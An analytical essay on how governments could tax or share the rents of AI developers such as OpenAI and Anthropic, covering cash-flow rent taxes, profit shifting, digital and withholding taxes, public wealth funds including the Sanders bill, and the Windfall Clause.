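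The main argument for these charges, as for royalties, is that they raise money early. OpenAI is still losing money, so a tax on its profits would raise nothing for now. A charge on electricity or chips would raise revenue even if competition kept developers' profits permanently low.

These charges are also easier to audit. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* shows that the government collects the chip tariff through ordinary import declarations. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes in general have the advantage of using systems that companies and officials already understand. They add that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger majority in the Senate.

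Rates would have to stay low because any charge that ignores costs must be affordable for the least profitable activity the government wants to keep. An electricity tax that a record-storage company can afford will take very little from a successful AI developer. A higher rate for AI would bring back the problem of deciding which computing counts as AI.

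## A rent tax on the profits of AI developers

Unlike a charge on electricity or tokens, a cash-flow tax lets companies deduct their costs, so a government could set a much higher rate without stopping worthwhile projects. Korinek and Lockwood note that such a tax can in theory fall only on economic rent if companies deduct investment immediately and cannot deduct interest. But if the United States had charged one in 2026, the government would have owed OpenAI billions of dollars.

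### The tax base

At a rate of 40%, the tax on an AI developer would be:

tax = 40% × (receipts − spending on compute, staff, data and other costs)

Receipts would include subscriptions, fees per request and advertising. A developer would deduct the full cost of chips and data centres when it bought them. Money from shareholders and lenders would not count as a receipt, so interest and dividends could not be deducted.

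Leaving finance out of the tax base makes a large difference for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it from a rise in the value of the company's convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. The table shows how much a 40% tax would collect or refund under different measures of profit for that quarter.

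| Measure | Result, $ billion | Tax at 40%, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −23.3 | −9.3 |
| Operating result | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Operating result before a $2 billion donation charge | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Adjusted result, which also leaves out staff shares | 2.6 | 1.0 |

A tax on the net result would have the government pay Anthropic $9.3 billion because investors had come to value the company more highly. The adjusted result overstates profit because it leaves out pay in shares. A developer that gives an engineer $1 million in shares could instead have sold them and paid her in cash, so the law should treat the shares as wages. The donation charge comes from a scheme that matches employees' gifts to charity. Anthropic would get a small refund if the law treated this charge as a staff cost, but would owe $0.6 billion if the law treated it as a gift by the company.

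Operating results only approximate cash flow, because they spread the cost of equipment over several years and count sales when a company earns them, which may not be when customers pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, although the revaluation of its notes produced a reported loss of about $80 billion.

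Building data centres could push a developer's cash flow far below its operating profit. Under a symmetric 40% tax, a developer that earned $20 billion from its models and spent $100 billion on data centres in the same year would receive $32 billion from the treasury. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, according to Nolan, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Under the same tax, the government would bear about $358 billion of this spending in return for 40% of any earnings it produced.

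A developer should be able to pool its training runs for tax purposes, as oil companies in Norway pool their fields. Developers use the same researchers and chips for many models, and lessons from a failed run may help a later one succeed, so separate accounts for each model would be largely arbitrary. Separate accounts would also mean taxing successful models without giving relief for failed ones. But with pooling, a growing developer could keep deducting the cost of its next model from the income from its current one, and the treasury might wait many years for its first payment.

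The law would also need a rule for money that developers spent before the tax began. If they could not deduct any of it, the tax would fall on quasi-rent, the return on investments already made, as Australia's first mining tax threatened to do. Letting them deduct their market value instead would repeat the mistake of Australia's second mining tax. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, spread over 25 years, would give it deductions of $50 billion a year, about as much as its revenue. It would be better to let developers deduct their actual past losses, increased by a normal return.

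### Losses and refunds

Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. If those losses were close to its cash flow, a symmetric 40% tax would have paid the company about $4.4 billion for the third quarter and $8.4 billion for the two quarters combined. Counting shares given to staff as a cost would raise the third-quarter payment to $5.4 billion.

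Few governments would write that cheque. The usual alternative is to let the company carry its loss forward with uplift. After five years at 10%, the third-quarter loss would become:

10.9 × 1.1⁵ = $17.6 billion

That deduction would save OpenAI $7.0 billion in tax in 2031. If the company requires a 10% return and is certain to use the deduction, the saving is worth $4.4 billion today, the same as the refund. If it requires a 20% return, the saving is worth $2.8 billion. If it requires 10% but has a 50% chance of never making enough profit to use the deduction, the saving is worth $2.2 billion.

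The lack of refunds would affect which models get built. In the earlier example, two developers each spent $10 billion, and the winner earned $23 billion a year later while the loser earned nothing. Without refunds, the winner deducts $11 billion, pays $4.8 billion in tax and keeps $18.2 billion. Before the race, each developer can expect only $9.1 billion, less than it has to spend, so neither enters. If one company ran both projects, it could deduct $22 billion, pay $0.4 billion in tax and still make a profit. A rent tax without refunds would therefore further concentrate an industry that already has few companies.

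A rent tax that covered a company's whole business would favour Google, because Google could immediately deduct its AI losses from its large search profits, while OpenAI would have to wait until it had profits.

Refunds would also reward fraud, because a developer would receive $40 in cash for each $100 of costs it invented. Korinek and Lockwood consider it difficult to treat gains and losses symmetrically in practice. A government could limit fraud by giving refunds only for payments that its auditors can check and that go to unrelated suppliers, but the tax would then favour spending on chips over spending on research staff.

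A wider tax base would make refunds more affordable. A 40% tax on Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit would raise $31 billion, about seven times OpenAI's refund, before any allowance for Nvidia's past research, which it would also need. Taxing chip designers and cloud companies at the same rate would capture rent that developers now pay them. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. A tax on developers alone would let them deduct that premium without taxing the suppliers who receive it.

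### How profits could leave

A developer can move the rights to a model abroad by signing a contract with an affiliate. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on each of two models and the treasury refunds $8 billion of the total. Internal tests then show that one model will earn $23 billion and the other nothing. The developer sells the rights to the profitable model to an affiliate in a low-tax country for $11 billion, which it justifies as cost plus 10%. The treasury collects $4.4 billion on the sale instead of $9.2 billion on the model's income.

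If the developer had sold both models before anyone knew the results, $11 billion for each might have been fair. The treasury loses revenue because the company knows more than the tax office and chooses which model to move. Zambia can check a copper sale against a public price, but no exchange quotes a price for the rights to an unreleased model. A law could let officials revise the sale price once they see what the model earns, although companies would dispute how much of that income came from the original model rather than later improvements.

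Countries that only buy AI have a harder time taxing developers' profits. Suppose customers in one country pay 100 for a developer's services. The local subsidiary spends 10 on sales staff and pays a licence fee of 85 to an affiliate that holds the rights. It reports a profit of 5, so a 40% tax raises 2. If training and compute for those customers cost 60, the group's true profit from them is 30 and the tax should have raised 12. The developer may not have a local subsidiary at all. Wossnig points out that British customers of a company like OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish affiliate or its American parent.

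Developers can also shift profit through the price they pay for compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, drawing on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's costs in 2025 at $34 billion and says that close to half went to Microsoft, which supplies its compute and owns part of the company. If Microsoft charged 10% too much on $16 billion of compute, OpenAI would save about $600 million in tax at a 40% rate. OpenAI's other shareholders would lose from the overcharge, which limits the incentive to overcharge. Google has no such check because it designs chips, runs data centres and trains models within one group.

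Google could also report AI income as income from other products. If an AI model writes the answers in its search engine, the company can attribute the advertising revenue to search and the cost of the model to AI. Taxing all of a company's rent would avoid this problem, but it would turn the AI tax into a general reform of company tax.

### A simulation of Britain

Wossnig's June 2026 simulation tests which taxes can capture AI rent that flows abroad. It follows 2,000 simulated households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world for 600 periods. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over cognitive work. The AI's foreign owner charges a markup equal to a quarter of the output of the cognitive side of the economy. British businesses pay this markup as a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits.

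In the mature economy the fee comes to about 13% of national output each year. The table gives average results after period 250.

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, % of output | Share of British capital in foreign hands at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI value created in Britain | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
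| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Company tax raises almost nothing in the simulation because of two assumptions: the fee is fully deductible, and competition reduces the return on ordinary capital to about zero. The simulation does not test whether tax officials could challenge the fee, so it shows the effect of successful profit shifting but not how often profit shifting would succeed. Varying the markup, which Wossnig calls illustrative, between 10% and 40% changes the amounts but not the ranking of the policies.

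The ownership figures are less certain because they assume that the foreign owner spends all its fees on British assets. If it spent them on British goods instead, its share would fall to zero, but British output would be about 70% of its level in the main version.

Two further tests weaken the case for the levies. When the owner responds to tax by offering less AI in Britain, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises with the rate up to 40%, the highest levy tested. But Wossnig capped the damage in each period, so it remains possible that a high rate would eventually reduce revenue. When the owner can also book its fees through a low-tax country, revenue from a broad set of taxes drops from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Moving data centres abroad does not change the levy, which depends on where customers use the AI.

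### Digital, withholding and minimum taxes

A digital services tax is a charge on revenue from a country's users. Britain has levied one at 2% on some large digital businesses since 2020. The next table applies this tax and a withholding tax on licence fees to the earlier example, in which customers pay 100 and the licence fee is 85. In the second case, training and compute cost 95 instead of 60, so the group loses 5.

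| Tax in the customers' country | Group profit of 30 | Group loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on the group's true profit | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| 40% on the subsidiary's reported profit | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2% digital services tax | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5% withholding tax | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 30% withholding tax | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Neither remedy depends on the company's reported profit, but both have the faults of a royalty. A 30% withholding tax takes most of the profit in the good case and makes the bad case far worse. Britain could not easily charge that rate, because tax treaties commonly cap withholding between the low single digits and the mid-teens. If customers pay a foreign developer directly, there may also be no licence fee from which to withhold tax.

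Low rates on revenue are more practical. Wossnig reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from models. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, this would raise $510 million. That is a fifth of the company's adjusted profit, but the levy would nearly double its operating loss.

The global minimum tax reduces the gain from putting model rights in a tax haven. It aims to make groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% tax wherever they report their profits. Moving 100 of profit from a country with a 40% tax to one with no tax would then save 25 instead of 40. But governments agreed in 2026 to exempt American groups from its main rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American.

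Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes to build on this system. The organisation would raise the minimum rate for the most profitable multinationals, perhaps to 25%, which it roughly estimates would bring in at least $400 billion a year. It would also give customers' countries a larger share of profits than they would receive under Pillar One, a stalled part of the same international reform. Pillar One would let those countries tax a quarter of a large group's profit above 10% of revenue:

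country's tax base = 25% × (profit − 10% of revenue) × country's share of sales

If a developer had revenue of $200 billion and a profit of $60 billion, countries would share out $10 billion of that profit to tax. France, with a tenth of the sales, could tax $1 billion. Windfall Trust would raise the 25% gradually, perhaps to 50%, which would double the amount France could tax without increasing the total profit that countries can tax.

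The proposal's main strength is that dividing profit by a formula makes the size of a licence fee largely irrelevant. But profit above 10% of revenue can include a normal return on investment as well as rent. A developer with revenue of 100, a profit of 30 and 300 invested in data centres earns a return of 10%, which may be no more than normal, yet the formula treats 20 of its profit as excess. Higher rates for larger profits have the same weakness. Windfall Trust suggests that OpenAI might pay 30% or more if it earned $100 billion, but that profit would be only a 10% return if investors had put in $1 trillion. Windfall Trust also acknowledges that companies might split themselves up to stay in lower tax brackets, and that the plan has little chance while the United States opposes it.

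The United States also opposes taxes that countries adopt alone. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The European Union had ratified such a deal the day before and did not back down, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* says the threat covers taxes on digital products and services generally, which would presumably include AI.

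Trump may be unable to carry out the threat at once, because in February the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. He could still impose tariffs by slower routes. Between 2019 and 2021 the United States investigated several countries' digital taxes and prepared 25% tariffs, which it then suspended. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped a similar levy. A country that sells $50 billion of goods a year to the United States would risk a lot for a levy that might raise $1 billion. A rent tax on all companies, including domestic ones, would be harder to portray as an attack on American firms, but it would also miss the profits those firms book elsewhere.

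### A windfall tax or a schedule set in advance

If developers' profits rise sharply, governments will come under pressure to tax them as a windfall. By then the failed companies will have closed, so a tax on the survivors' profits would fall partly on quasi-rent and could discourage future investment, as in oil and mining.

A legislature could instead pass a schedule of tax rates now, to be triggered by a developer's return on its total spending since the law began. Britain's new oil levy starts at a set price per barrel, but a price trigger would not suit AI, because prices for a given capability keep falling even as companies grow. For example, the law could charge nothing until a developer had recovered its spending plus 10% a year, then 25% of further receipts, rising to 50% once it had recovered its spending plus 25% a year. The table shows the tax on a model that costs $10 billion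 and earns its revenue a year later.

| Receipts, $ billion | Tax, $ billion | Share of receipts above $11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 16 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 30 | 9.1 | 48% |

Korinek and Lockwood favour early work on ways to identify and tax rent, because this ability will become more valuable as capital's share of income grows. A law passed now would probably collect little for several years, since Wossnig reports that the leading developers do not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030. Low early revenue might help the law survive. Australia's government planned how to spend its mining tax before it settled the design, and the shortfall became an argument for repeal.

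Developers would still resist a tax they did not yet have to pay. OpenAI's valuation depends on large future profits, so it would drop when the law passed, as salmon companies' shares did in Norway.

With a schedule, investors know what they will owe, but it doesn't solve the problem of losses. In the race between two developers, the winner would owe $5.6 billion in tax out of its $23 billion. Each developer could then expect only $8.7 billion from an outlay of $10 billion. The government would have to refund part of the losses, or start the higher rate at a return well above 25%, to keep such gambles worthwhile.

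### Which countries would be paid

A few American companies earn most of the revenue from paid models, but their customers are all over the world. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The table divides a 40% tax on $30 billion of rent earned by a hypothetical developer with the same pattern of sales.

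| Rule | United States, $ billion | All other countries, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The home country taxes everything | 12 | 0 |
| Countries share a quarter of the rent by sales | 11 | 1 |
| Countries share half of the rent by sales | 10 | 2 |
| Countries share all of the rent by sales | 8 | 4 |

Current practice is closer to the top of the table. Windfall Trust says that Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, although less than half of its revenue comes from there. The United States has an obvious interest in keeping this arrangement. If it let developers credit foreign taxes against their US tax bills, every dollar France collected could reduce US tax revenue by a dollar. Without that credit, two 40% taxes could take 80% of the same profit.

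To divide the income according to sales, officials must also know where the sales take place. About 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which may know more about the final customer than Anthropic does. A multinational bank can buy tokens in New York and use them in 30 countries. OpenAI now sells advertising too, so an American company could pay it to reach users in India, and both countries would have a claim to the income.

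Under a symmetric tax, countries that take a share of a developer's profits should also bear a share of its losses. If a third of OpenAI's sales were abroad, other countries would have owed it about $1.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Most governments would refuse to pay a foreign company for losing money, and poor ones could not afford to. They could charge a small levy on revenue instead, though a developer would sometimes owe it without having made a profit.

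Sharing by sales would send most of the foreign portion to rich countries, because their companies and residents spend the most on AI. A poor country could lose a lot from AI while buying little of it. If an American bank replaced a call centre in the Philippines with an AI system bought in New York, the sale would count as American, and the Philippines would receive nothing from it under any rule in the table.

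## Public shares in AI companies and profit-sharing pledges

OpenAI makes no profit to tax, but investors already pay a high price for its shares. Some recent proposals would therefore give the public shares in AI companies instead of waiting for taxable profits. OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to take half of every large AI company. The Windfall Clause, an older idea, would have developers promise to give away part of any enormous future profits.

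### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund for all American citizens. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and in the much larger group of firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the OpenAI web page that introduces the paper, calls the paper's ideas "exploratory".

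Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once been more specific. Gardels quotes his suggestion that companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept all the shares it received, its stake in each company would grow as follows:

fund's stake after n years = 1 − 0.975ⁿ

The stake would pass 5% in the third year, reach 22% after ten years and exceed half after 28.

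The reported offer to the Trump administration is far smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, values the stake using OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The shares would be worth about $125 for each of 340 million US residents. If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each resident would get about $6 a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought later in the year, the stake would be worth $184 a person and pay about $9 a year.

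OpenAI would donate the shares, and it wants other developers, reportedly including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to do the same. None of the three had publicly agreed by early July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which owns 26% of the company and controls it, would also have to decide what voting rights the new shares carry.

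Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. Shareholders who give up 5% of a company break even if the government's goodwill raises its value by only about 5.3%. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that developers may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

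### The Intel precedent

The US government already owns shares in several companies. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, and by July 2026 Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios. Chip shares in general had also risen sharply, so the gain is weak evidence of the government's skill as an investor.

In the Intel deal, unlike in the AI proposals, the government paid for its stake, mostly with grants it had already promised under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. No such law covers AI developers. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

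Schena counts 30 government investments of this kind since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. Their income goes back to the government with no set purpose. President Trump ordered work on a national wealth fund in February 2025, but the administration has made little progress, so no fund exists to receive OpenAI's shares.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee that day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described passage as unlikely under Republican control. However, Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of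 AI companies' stock to a public fund.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the fund half of its shares. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100, halving every existing owner's stake. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

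Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Google, for example, would have to split its search engine from the AI work that search increasingly depends on.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Commissioners could not own AI shares or take a job with an AI company for five years after leaving.

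The appointment rules protect the commission less well. The president would choose every commissioner from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held the presidency and both chambers would control all the lists, and the main limit on it would be that no more than four commissioners could come from any one party.

Taking tax payments in shares has a loose legal precedent. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But that was a state tax, and the US Constitution requires the federal government to divide any direct tax on property among the states by population. This is presumably why the bill calls its charge an excise on AI activity.

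### Can the fund pay $1,000 each?

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right:

5% × $7 trillion / 340 million people = about $1,030

Finding the cash is harder. The bill says that payments must not require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. But companies pay the same dividend on every share, so to pay the fund $350 billion a year, they would have to pay private shareholders another $350 billion. The total of $700 billion is more than twice Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit, annualized.

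Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter. If it had paid that amount entirely as dividends every quarter for a year, the fund's half would have come to about $165 a person. OpenAI and Anthropic have no operating profit to distribute, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable. The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but companies would then have less to invest.

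The $7 trillion estimate also uses current share prices, which would probably fall if a commission with goals other than profit held half of each company's votes. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments to the public would shrink. If AI shares fell by 53%, as all shares do in the Norwegian fund's "AI correction" scenario, the payment would drop to about $480. This would happen quickly, because the bill averages the fund's value over one year, compared with five in Alaska.

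### A one-time tax that continues

Sanders describes the charge as a one-time tax. A one-time tax on existing shares would not discourage investment if investors believed the government would never repeat it. It would still take quasi-rent as well as rent, because shareholders would lose half the value of everything they had already built.

However, the bill also requires a company to give the fund a free share for each new one it issues later, including shares for staff. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1,000 billion, and the company sells $50 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the shares are now worth:

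| Owner | Before, $ billion | After, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 500 | 525 |
| Existing private shareholders | 500 | 475 |
| New investors | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,050 |

The existing private shareholders lose $25 billion on an investment that should have left them no worse off. They break even only if a data centre that costs $50 billion is worth $100 billion. A symmetric cash-flow tax at 50% would avoid this because the state would pay half the cost.

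Nvidia could avoid the problem by investing its own profits, half of which would already belong to the fund. OpenAI would have much more trouble because it depends on new investors. Start-ups would face the tax when their sales reached $200 million. In the earlier race between two developers, each spent $10 billion for an even chance of earning $23 billion. If the winner's investors had to give up half of the earnings, each developer could expect to earn only $5.75 billion, and the fund would bear none of the loser's costs.

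### What Anthropic has published

The bill's preamble overstates Anthropic's position by citing the company as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national funds with AI stakes among nine ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts, and says the ideas do not necessarily represent the company's views. It includes these funds only for a scenario of rapid change with dramatic job losses. One example is a British "AI Bond", which would invest in AI infrastructure and spread the returns across the country.

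Anthropic came closer to a proposal in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it set out policies for US unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, when the actual rate was 4.3%. For the last case, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of distributing company shares, though the company admits it is "less certain about the right answers here". The document gives no percentage for a public stake and does not offer any of Anthropic's own shares.

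### How these funds differ from resource funds

| Fund | Source of its assets | Holdings | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Petroleum revenue | Shares, bonds and other assets abroad | About 3% over time |
| Alaska | Part of the state's royalties, plus extra deposits | A broad range of investments | Up to 5% of a five-year average |
| OpenAI's proposal | Undecided, possibly donated shares | AI companies and firms that use AI | Undecided |
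| Sanders bill | New shares issued without payment | AI companies only | 5% of a one-year average |

Norway and Alaska saved money from resources they already owned. The Hoover Institution objects that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on continued innovation by private firms, which a transfer of ownership could discourage. Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's shared knowledge. This claim has the same difficulties as Leahey's proposal to tax training data like oil.

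One advantage of free shares over Norway's purchases at market prices is that they give the government part of the rent that investors already expect.

Concentrating the fund in AI is risky, but easier to defend than concentrating an oil fund in oil. If oil prices collapse, an oil state loses revenue just when its fund loses value. An AI fund could instead act as insurance for workers. If AI replaces many of them and enriches its owners, the payments rise when people need them. If AI falls short of expectations, the payments fall, but more people keep their jobs.

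The insurance works only if AI companies keep the gains. If competition passed most of them to users or other businesses, a worker who lost her job would receive little from a fund that owned only AI companies. OpenAI's broader portfolio would cover more of these cases.

### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in AI companies gains when they become more valuable and loses when it regulates them strictly. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that this would tempt officials to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Sanders and Schneier expect that if Nvidia's growth doubled the value of the public's stake, the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

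OpenAI's offer would create a conflict of interest, because when Axios reported it, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give the government a reason to favour it over rivals. Equal stakes in all the large developers would remove that bias, but the government would still lose money if a new competitor or a free model drove prices down.

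Sanders and Schneier say dependence on oil companies has held back Norway's climate policy. But Norway depends on oil mainly through taxes and its direct ownership of fields, and its wealth fund invests only abroad. Any government that relies on an industry's money has some interest in that industry's growth. Sanders and Schneier instead propose a tax on data centres' energy, which would also raise more when data centres used more power.

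Shares probably sharpen the conflict, because their price reacts immediately. A safety rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion in a day, as much as two years of payments. Under a profits tax, the cost would appear gradually in the accounts and be harder to blame on the rule.

One remedy is for the government to hold non-voting shares, or to promise not to use its votes, as it largely did at Intel. This would prevent officials from running companies, but the government would still profit from weak regulation. It would also defeat one of Senator Sanders's main aims, letting the public block harmful decisions.

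An independent manager would give the fund some independence from politicians. Hoover's model is Canada's public pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. Its board appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and changing the law that governs the fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. But even a fully independent manager cannot remove the legislature's conflict of interest, since the legislature would both write AI law and spend the fund's income.

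Broad holdings reduce the conflict itself. Technology companies make up about 23% of Norway's fund. If technology shares fell 10% and nothing else changed, a $7 trillion fund with the same mix would lose about $160 billion, compared with $700 billion for a fund of that size held entirely in technology shares. A $7 trillion fund that began with only AI shares would have to sell most of them to reach Norway's mix, which would take more than 15 years at $350 billion a year. A fund that received cash from a tax could buy a broad index from the start.

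Congress faced a similar choice in the 1930s, when Social Security, the new public pension system, was expected to build up large reserves. Hoover recounts that business groups and Senator Arthur Vandenberg feared the power that owning company shares would give the federal government. Congress limited the reserves to government bonds, which avoided the conflict but gave up any share in company profits.

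Sanders and Schneier would pursue the senator's two aims separately, using taxes to share the money and publicly run AI models to influence the industry. Their example of such a model is Apertus, from Switzerland. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, so for now it puts little pressure on the companies that develop them.

### The Windfall Clause

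A company can also commit to sharing its profits without government involvement. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding contract to donate part of any profits larger than any company has ever earned. They suggested treating profits above roughly 1% of world output as a windfall, with small payments due just below that level. Each of their illustrative rates applies only to the profit within its bracket, as with income tax. The dollar figures here assume world output of $120 trillion.

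| Annual profit before tax, share of world output | In dollars | Rate on this slice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $1,080 billion plus 20% of $800 billion, or about $171 billion. Nvidia would owe $1.9 billion a year if it had signed the pledge and kept earning at its latest quarterly rate, about $310 billion a year. OpenAI would owe $50 million a year if it earned the $125 billion a year needed to justify its valuation.

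The threshold is deliberately high. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that US company law allows directors to sign the pledge because its expected cost is low and it earns the company goodwill from staff, customers and governments. A developer is also more likely to agree before it knows whether it will win the market. But the expected cost is low because the pledge will probably never apply, so it cannot replace a tax on ordinary AI rent.

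The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", which would receive the money, spend it for public benefit and be able to sue if the company refused to pay. Unlike revenue from a national tax, the money could go to people anywhere, including workers in countries that buy little AI.

Enforcement would be difficult once trillions of dollars were at stake. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of such a contract under English law, warns that a developer might pay dividends to avoid triggering the clause. Measuring profit before tax and dividends, as O'Keefe and colleagues do, would stop dividends from reducing the amount owed, but the company might have no cash left to pay it. The analysis recommends expressly banning such conduct and adding a general duty to act in good faith. The contract would also need to cover affiliates, or a developer could move its best model to a company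 that had not signed.

Developers that sign a windfall clause could find it harder to raise money than rivals that do not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models competition between developers and finds that signing would benefit them in a wide range of cases. No leading developer is known to have signed, although OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which suggests that a voluntary limit may not last once investors expect to reach it.

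### The intelligence curse

Even a well-run fund might change how a government treats its citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states educate people, keep them healthy and respect their rights partly because they need their work and taxes. Some oil states can neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil. If AI did most work, governments and companies everywhere could earn their income without most people's labor, and those people would also lose the power to strike. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent this, as in Norway. They recommend strengthening democracy and spreading AI tools that make individuals more productive before people lose their economic importance.

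The research on oil and democracy is disputed and only partly supports this argument. Andersen and Ross found that oil hinders transitions to democracy, which is different from destroying an established democracy. But no oil state has been able to do without workers, so the past may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI does nearly all the work.

AI developers in a large economy like the United States also depend on customers at home with money to spend, whereas an oil state can sell to foreigners while its own citizens are poor. This dependence gives citizens some protection, but it would weaken if AI companies came to sell mainly to one another, as in the last stage Korinek and Lockwood describe.

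The US government still relies heavily on workers, collecting more than four-fifths of its roughly $5 trillion in annual revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. Even if the companies could pay it, the Sanders fund's $350 billion would equal about 7% of that revenue, while Norway's fund covers a quarter of the country's budget. The danger Drago and Laine describe would come mainly from a collapse in wages, which could happen with or without a public fund.

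If wages did collapse, people would depend on whoever controlled the AI income, so it would matter whether they owned shares themselves or received payments from the state. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would decide each year how to spend the fund's income, much as Alaska's legislature now sets the dividend. Axios reports that Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people their own investments, with priority for those whose jobs AI threatens. A government could still tax or seize these accounts, but it would be taking property people already owned, whereas it can cut a yearly payment by approving less.
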